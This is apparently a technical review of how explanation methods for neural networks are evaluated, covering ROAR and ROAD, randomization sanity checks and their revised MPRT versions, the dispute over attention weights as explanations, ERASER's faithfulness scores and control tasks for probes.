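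Shah and colleagues considered the lack of a known correct answer a key shortcoming of ROAR, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset that supplies one. Each picture consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The networks classified 99.99% of the pictures correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers, so they were not relying on it. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients no longer highlighted the pattern. Shah and colleagues concluded that gradients highlight places where useful features appear in other pictures, even if the current picture has none there, and called this feature leakage. Since the blanking test used the original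 networks, the data-versus-model objection does not apply to it. The test supports ROAR's result for plain gradients, but not its results for other methods.

### The shape of the holes gives away the label

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further flaw in ROAR. For example, a network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR replaces it with a patch of uniform colour. The retrained network can still classify the picture correctly from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

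They express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels were removed, and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information that the mask's shape gives about the class. The third would offset the second if the mask were hard to recognize in the altered picture. But if the removed pixels are all filled with the same colour, the network can reconstruct the mask exactly, so the third term drops to zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

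To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it identified the class almost 80% of the time using masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. This casts doubt on the very poor score that SmoothGrad received from Hooker and colleagues, because a retrained network could have reached much of its accuracy from the pattern of removed pixels.

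Their remedy is to fill the holes so they are hard to see. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the procedure solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the averaging.

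Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. The table shows how closely different versions of the test agreed on how to rank the methods, measured by rank correlation (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

| Comparison | Uniform colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
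| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) omits retraining because, with the new way of filling in removed pixels, retraining made little difference to the ranking. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. The new filling also reversed some results. Among the methods based on Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad had been worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling, it was best in both orders.

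ROAD skips the retraining and returns to testing the original model, which removes the objection about redundant copies. This also brings back distribution shift, though less of it, because the filled pictures look more natural than pictures with holes. The higher agreement is evidence of reliability, as Tomsett and colleagues use the word, but not of validity. Rong and colleagues themselves doubt that perfect agreement would be desirable, since one method may be good at finding the important pixels and another at finding the irrelevant ones.

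### Blurry maps score better

The NeurIPS reviewers had also suspected that ROAR might favour a particular style of map. Two of them asked for a test of Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, but the published experiments did not include it. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet would have taken too much computation, and found Grad-CAM among the three best methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a method that came slightly behind Grad-CAM. Its developers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own maps.

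*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* turned this suspicion into a general argument. The paper first appeared in April 2023, its authors revised it in January 2026, and it was part of the programme of the machine learning conference ICML that year. It relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem which holds that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let Z be the model's decision function, X the picture, A the attribution map and Ã a version of the map that someone has blurred without consulting the model. Then

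I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Blurring a map adds no information about the model. If blurring still improves the ROAR score, a better score alone is not evidence that a map is more informative about the model.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, the SVHN dataset of house numbers and the CUB-200 dataset of birds. The team processed the maps with either a Gaussian filter, which blurs them, or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. For most methods and removal levels, both lowered the retrained network's accuracy and so improved the ROAR score. Grad-CAM was an exception, probably because its maps are already coarse. The team then measured the roughness of the unprocessed maps by their total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across attribution methods, depending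 on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

ROAD did not remove the bias. Blurring and max-pooling also improved the average ROAD score in most comparisons, though the size of the effect varied by method and dataset.

A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10. If a map removes scattered pixels, a network can infer most of them from the pixels around them, but a blurry map removes whole patches along with their surroundings. This would also explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which removed whole objects, did so well in the original experiment.

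The inequality alone is limited evidence against ROAR, because ROAR scores a ranking of pixels, and two maps can contain the same information but rank the pixels differently. Multiplying every score by −1, for example, loses no information but reverses the ranking, and any sensible metric should react to that. Blurring loses information but might improve the ranking by averaging out noise. Squaring also discards information, and it improved the scores in the original ROAR experiment. The empirical evidence is more damaging. If roughness predicts most of the differences between methods, a researcher who sees one method beat another on ROAR cannot tell whether its maps are more faithful or only smoother. The paper recommends reporting the roughness of the maps next to the score, but does not call for abandoning ROAR or ROAD.

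### ROAR and ROAD in 2026

Researchers still use both tests. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey included ROAR-style retraining in their survey of attribution methods and their evaluation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used ROAR on CIFAR-10 and described it as more rigorous than ordinary removal tests. With half the pixels removed, the new method lowered accuracy to about 30%, further than any competing method did, and the paper concludes that it identifies the features essential to the model's decisions most accurately. The data-versus-model objection weakens that conclusion. If the method's maps are also smoother than its competitors', the blurriness bias could also explain the result.

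In November 2026, *TIB* used ROAR as one of three groups of metrics for explanations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. *TIB* removed the top 25% of pixels or words and then fine-tuned the existing model, which takes less compute than training from scratch.

Some of the objections are weaker outside image classification. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applied ROAR to tables of census and credit card data. It averaged the scores over all the people in a table and removed the same columns for everyone, so the pattern of removal could not reveal any one person's label. The objection about blurriness doesn't apply either, because the columns have no spatial arrangement. Redundancy is still a problem, because a remaining column may contain the same information as a removed one.

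*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of Grad-CAM and related methods, includes ROAD among its metrics. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a network to produce attribution maps, reports ROAD scores to show that the network's good results are not an artefact of its training objective. ROAD is also a removal test, so the check is only partly independent.

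## 2018–2024: testing whether explanations change when the model is randomised

Deletion curves and ROAR alter the input, whereas randomization tests alter only the model. If an attribution map describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

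### The two tests

The parameter randomization test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the first one.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized a model's layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and called this cascading randomization. They also ran a version that randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. For a model as simple as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. It is less obvious that this will happen in a deep network.

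The data randomization test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method gives this network the same maps as one trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how pictures relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

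The main experiments used the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, randomized in 17 blocks, and two smaller networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The team measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using absolute values and one keeping the signs. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, the team compared random noise with the gradient maps for 50 pictures. The average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero, so a high value would mean that two maps had something in common.

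### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. The maps from both failed methods stayed the same in the parameter test, however many layers the team randomized. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backprop map was nearly indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. In the label test, Guided Backprop's maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

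The results for Integrated Gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input, depended on the measure. After several blocks had been randomized, a viewer could still make out the bird in the explanation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, so even a random gradient produces a noisy copy of the input image.

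Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing, and the measures did not always support their verdicts. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector ignores the network, so its output stays the same in both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector images with attribution maps and found them strikingly similar. Maps from Guided Backprop and its variants were the closest match. They warned that confirmation bias could lead a viewer to accept the edges as the reason for the network's answer.

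They also showed how edges can appear in a map even when the network has learned nothing. Their example was a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is flat, but it changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the map even if the filter is random. They suggested only tentatively that the same might happen in deeper networks.

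### Integrated Gradients and the missing signs

The earliest objection came before the main paper was out. Four of its authors had reported similar findings in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) and traced the method's apparent failure to how the workshop paper measured similarity.

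Integrated Gradients compares a picture with a reference picture, in this case a black one, and always gives zero to pixels that are the same in both. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, so the maps it produces for any two networks are identical over most of that picture, whatever the networks' weights.

Suppose a picture has four black pixels and two white ones. One network's map gives the white pixels +3 and −2, and another's gives them −2 and +3. The maps differ on which white pixel counts for the answer and which counts against it.

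| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all six pixels | 0.92 |
| Signs kept, all six pixels | −1 |

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the parameter test on 50 MNIST pictures. With absolute values, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' explanations stayed near 1. Without the black pixels, it dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised. They traced the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input, since multiplying the same picture by two unrelated random vectors gave a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

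The main paper responded to the criticism by reporting both signed and absolute correlations, so its verdict on Integrated Gradients was mixed. The disagreement about pictures remained. Sundararajan and Taly blamed the display of absolute values and recommended showing positive and negative scores separately. They also agreed that visualization needed more work, since people look at the picture and not at the numbers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* goes further, arguing that even a good metric would not be enough if users judge the map by eye.

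### The verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned Guided Backprop's failure on the randomisation test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the map for a random network may highlight the digit, just as a correct map for a trained network does. The two maps can then look alike even if the method depends on the model. ImageNet pictures, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

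In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it influences both the trained network and the pictures used for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps over several tasks:

effect(x) = Σ [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ] × P(t | x), summed over tasks t

Here S is the map for picture x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability that the picture came from that task. The original test covers only the ordinary tasks. The revised test also includes tasks designed so that a trained network must ignore part of the picture or look for something unusual.

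In one such task, half of the pictures were missing the bottom half of the digit, and the network had to detect this. In another, some pictures had a rectangle or a circle added, and one network named the shape while a second named the digit. For a more realistic version, Yona and Greenfeld placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Plain gradients did the same, so the revised test did not favour either method.

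The evidence for this is a set of example maps compared by eye, which is weaker than the similarity scores in the original paper. It is still enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never reacts to the model, because a single clear reaction disproves it. An edge detector would fail on every task, whichever pictures the designer chose. Yona and Greenfeld concluded from their result that a carefully performed test may be so easy to pass that it hardly separates the methods in use.

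### Images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the kind of data also matters. They tested Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the input, on an Inception network for images and on BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

On images, the version without the multiplier looked random once the third layer had been randomized, while the version with it still showed the picture and had an SSIM score about twice as high. On text, the median similarity to the original explanation was close to zero for both versions. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and researchers add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so the influence of the multiplier disappears.

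Part of this contrast comes from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation instead, it fell to about zero for images and text, with both versions of the method. The experiments were also small, as most results came from single inputs, with a check on ten. The researchers recommend comparing a map with and without the multiplier to see how much of it is just the input, and this advice does not depend on the contrast.

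### Randomization and occlusion rank methods differently

The objections so far concerned particular verdicts. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, asked whether the size of the change in an explanation indicates the method's quality. They compared the parameter test with an occlusion test, a relative of the deletion curve, on three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 images. The occlusion test took the 30 regions that a map ranked highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies and recorded the fall in the network's output.

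Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better than all three on the occlusion test. Several variants of LRP showed the same pattern. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their explanation of the conflict between the tests rests on arguments that anyone can check.

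**Noise gets the best score.** For a patch in map A and the same patch in map B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. The parameter test rewards low similarity. If the covariance cannot be negative, similarity is lowest when it is zero, which is what random noise provides. Take two patches with equal means, variances of 1 and C₂ = 0.01. With a covariance of 0.5, their SSIM is 0.50, and with a covariance of zero it is 0.005.

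A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues had already found in their calibration that random maps have a similarity of about zero. They used this to show that high similarity is meaningful, but Binder and colleagues pointed out that low similarity may not be.

Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, jumping in value between nearby pixels. A gradient map may therefore change completely because the weights were randomized, or because the map was so noisy that almost any disturbance would have had the same effect. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between maps. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2 on a scale where two unrelated maps score about 2.

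When a network is randomized from the top layer down, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. If these trained layers do not respond to a pixel, the randomized layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. A faithful map has to give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomization, so the two maps should stay partly alike. Binder and colleagues randomized the layers of VGG-16 above layer 12 and computed LRP maps with five sets of random weights. The surface of a lake, a patch of skin and the grass around a golf ball remained irrelevant in all five.

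Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose the large activations entering a neuron are at least K times the size of the small ones, and the weights are random with a mean of zero. If the large activations together push the neuron up, the probability that the small ones push it up even more is at most

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan( K × √(number of large / number of small) )

With K = 10 and equal numbers of small and large activations, the bound is about 3%. It weakens as small activations become more common, rising to 25% when there are a hundred for every large one. The probabilities estimated from the three trained networks were still fairly low.

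Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more after randomisation. When the team randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. The LRP map hardly changed either, because most of it came through the skip connection. A similar map was therefore correct, and a method could improve its randomisation score only by describing the network less accurately.

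The argument about the lower layers explains why maps stay similar after partial randomization, but not the X-ray result, where Guided Backprop produced the same map with no trained weights left. For that case, Adebayo and colleagues had cited theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input when the weights are random.

The conflict does not show that the occlusion ranking is correct either. Binder and colleagues concede that distribution shift and the choice of replacement value affect their occlusion test too. Noise alone may explain much of the disagreement, since it makes a map look sensitive to randomisation but also scatters its top-ranked pixels, which puts the map at a disadvantage in removal tests (see the section on ROAR).

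They concluded that researchers should use the parameter test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has an effect, and not to compare methods that pass. In the version accepted at the computer vision conference CVPR, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) added a warning that tuning an attribution method to do well on the test may favour noisier settings.

### The repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to make the check usable as a score again. They had presented a first version at a NeurIPS workshop as *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). They proposed two repairs, both with names that include MPRT, the usual abbreviation for the model parameter randomization test.

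To reduce noise, Smooth MPRT adds small random disturbances to 50 copies of the input, computes a map for each and compares the averaged maps. It also randomizes from the bottom up, so that the early layers no longer pass on what they have learned. On ImageNet, the gradient methods did worse than before, as Binder and colleagues would have predicted, and Guided Backprop hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise caused only a small part of that gap.

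Efficient MPRT gives up comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative increase after all the weights have been randomized:

score = ( ξ(random) − ξ(trained) ) / ξ(trained)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel scores, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. For example, if 70% of a trained network's pixel scores fall in one bin and 10% in each of three others, the entropy is 0.94. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over the four bins, the entropy is 1.39, which is 47% higher, so the score is 0.47. A positive score is good, on the assumption that a random network's explanation should be less orderly.

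The histogram removes the reward for being dissimilar, but it discards the position of every pixel. If randomization moved the highlighted area from the bird to the sky and left the distribution of scores unchanged, Efficient MPRT would give zero, as it would for an unchanged map. Hedström and colleagues list other limitations, including sensitivity to object size and the number of bins.

The rankings changed a great deal. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random map on four combinations of network and dataset. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backprop ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of the original paper. No method came first in all four combinations. The random map scored lower than it had on the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored lower still.

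Efficient MPRT and Smooth MPRT, two revised versions of the original MPRT, did moderately better than it in a test of the metrics' own reliability. Each scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons. However, the highest score was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the differences were smaller than their margin of error.

Hedström and colleagues also reported that the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods, including Guided Backprop, passed the yes-or-no check. Adebayo and colleagues had required a substantial difference and failed Guided Backprop. The check that Binder and colleagues wanted to keep therefore still requires deciding how much change is enough, and none of these papers provides a generally accepted threshold.

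### How researchers use the test now

Despite their objections, Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all accept that a method cannot explain a model if its maps never change when the model does. A failure is informative if it persists across tasks and when all weights are randomised, as it does for an edge detector. Passing is weak evidence, since plain gradients passed but highlighted a pattern on BlockMNIST that the network did not use.

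The degree of change has not proved reliable for ranking methods, because it depends on the similarity measure, the treatment of signs, the order in which layers are randomised and the task. Some researchers have used it to rank methods anyway. For example, *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, averages the correlation over all layers and uses the result as a score for comparing methods.

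Other papers use the test as a minimum requirement for a new method. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports that its method passes both the cascading and the single-layer versions. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a model places two inputs close together or far apart, found mostly low correlations after randomization and took them as evidence that its maps depend on the model. But randomizing the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. This exception may reflect the layer more than the method, and a pass-or-fail result would hide it.

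Researchers use Efficient MPRT partly because it takes little computation, needing only two maps per picture. *REPEAT* (2024) used it for that reason to test estimates of how uncertain an explanation is. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied it to classifiers of satellite and aerial images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists the parameter test as a measure of fidelity and notes that it can work for any explanation type with a suitable similarity measure. Researchers have since used randomized networks as a null model for sparse autoencoders as well.

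## 2019–2021: disputes over attention weights and probes in language models

Many language models computed a weight for each word as part of making a prediction, whereas heatmaps in computer vision came from a separate method applied to a trained network. By 2019, researchers often presented these attention weights as explanations. They also trained probes to find grammar in a model's activations. Critics challenged both practices, and researchers kept both tools but changed what they claimed the results showed.

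### Attention weights and importance

In the models at issue, an encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's state also carries information about the words around it. An attention layer then gives each word t a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted average

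h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

If a model gives "waste" most of the attention weight in a film review and calls the review negative, a reader might conclude that the word caused the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two consequences of this interpretation. If it is right, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction.

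In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With a BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's correlations were lower because it mixes information from different words. The heatmap colours a single word, but the weight applies to a state that the whole text may have influenced. They did not treat gradients as the correct answer. They also conceded that unimportant words might add noise to τ, although noise would have lowered the simpler encoder's correlations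 too.

In the second test in "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. Changing the weights did change the prediction for patients who had the disease, probably because a few words were enough to identify it.

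It is easy to find different attention weights that give the same prediction. Suppose three hidden states would contribute 4, 2 and 0 to the output if each had all the weight. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a weighted average of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, but the two heatmaps highlight entirely different words.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their second test. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, in a model whose other parts had learned to work with the original weights, and had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another does not make it false.

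In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. On two news datasets this hardly lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (on one of them it fell from 0.964 to 0.960). They dropped both datasets because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. The second test retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

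The third test trained a complete rival model to copy the original's predictions while using different attention:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. On IMDb film reviews, a rival model matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902), although its attention differed by an average distance of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different weights can accompany the same predictions. On most of the datasets, though, the rival model's predictions got worse as its attention moved away from the original, and much faster than expected from the hand-set weights.

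For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table shows the model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
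| Rival's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself, while the rival's weights did badly on three of the four datasets. The IMDb rival in this test classified reviews about as well as the original, so its strange weights had not hurt its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention learns real information about which words matter during ordinary training. But the simple model is different from the BiLSTM, so the test has the same limitation as ROAR. It shows that the highlighted words are informative about the label, but the BiLSTM may still have relied on others.

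### Two ideas of what an explanation must be

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that whether alternative explanations count against attention depends on what people want from an explanation. If it only has to be plausible, a second plausible explanation is no objection, and the right test is to ask people. If it has to be faithful, they agreed that the alternatives should worry anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation. A summary of their work on AIhub, *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), recommends testing attention separately for each task and model.

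Jacovi and Goldberg traced the dispute to two unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace had assumed that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar inputs and outputs, so they counted it against attention when two different heatmaps fit the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way, so they wanted a complete rival model. Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether either assumption is true. The second is doubtful, since two models can reach the same outputs by different steps.

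In "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg recommended that researchers state whether they are measuring plausibility or faithfulness, and that they not use human judgments to measure faithfulness. They also advised against using human labels, because these reflect what a model should do, while an explanation should also cover the model's mistakes. They argued that the claim that attention is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other.

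Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, though they did not supply a formula. They argued that any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic who looks long enough will find an input where the two diverge, and every method will fail if faithfulness is all or nothing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and argued that an explanation must also fit what people take it to mean about the causes of a decision.

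Researchers never agreed on a test to settle the attention dispute. Many settled on the weaker claim that attention offers at least "an" explanation, which the physics paper *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes as a consensus. Others add a check, as in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position but also deletes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. Other methods use attention as one component, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that combining it with gradients generally works better than using it alone.

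The original experiments mostly used classifiers that few people would build today. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the question to models that generate text, such as Llama 3.2. It redistributes 16% to 24% of the attention and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic researchers still present attention patterns as maps of the input, though they more often support them with interventions.

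### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Jain and Wallace both worked on *ERASER* (DeYoung et al., 2019), a benchmark that gave NLP a standard pair of faithfulness scores. It collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, called rationales. It measured plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with the human one. For faithfulness, it proposed comprehensiveness (how far the probability of the predicted class falls without the rationale) and sufficiency (how far it falls with only the rationale left). When a method scores every word, the benchmark takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and averages the results, as AOPC does for images.

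The results for film reviews were as follows.

| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets but scored lower on comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful. The comparison with LIME is firmer evidence for this than the comparison with gradients, because LIME beat attention on both faithfulness scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on every dataset. Gradients had worse sufficiency than attention on five datasets, though never by more than 0.015, so the two new metrics gave conflicting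 rankings of those methods from the start.

The objection about distribution shift applies to both scores, because they depend on how the model responds to fragments of text. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this by adding a detector that recognizes whether a text is complete, consists only of the rationale or has had the rationale removed. Complete texts go to the original model. For fragments, the system outputs whatever probability gives the best score. With attention as the explanation, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score and the explanations stayed the same. With random highlights, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME had scored with the unaltered model.

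The experiment shows that a model's behaviour on fragments can be unrelated to its behaviour on real texts. It does not show that published scores are wrong, because researchers do not normally rig their models like this. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that the highest and lowest possible scores differ between models, which is a less contrived problem. A higher score for one model therefore does not necessarily mean that its explanations are more faithful, although comparisons of methods on a single model are unaffected. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were still standard enough in 2026 that Shanklin and colleagues used them as leading examples of metrics that can reverse each other's rankings.

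### Control tasks for probes

Probe results were hard to interpret because probes also worked on untrained networks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to label parts of speech from the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, and it reached 96.6% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input reached 96.3%. The output of an untrained network still carries information about which word went in, so a probe can get most labels right by memorizing that "the" is a determiner and "cat" is a noun.

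To measure this memorization, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since no rule of grammar predicts these tags, a probe can only learn them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives the results in percentages.

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
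|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
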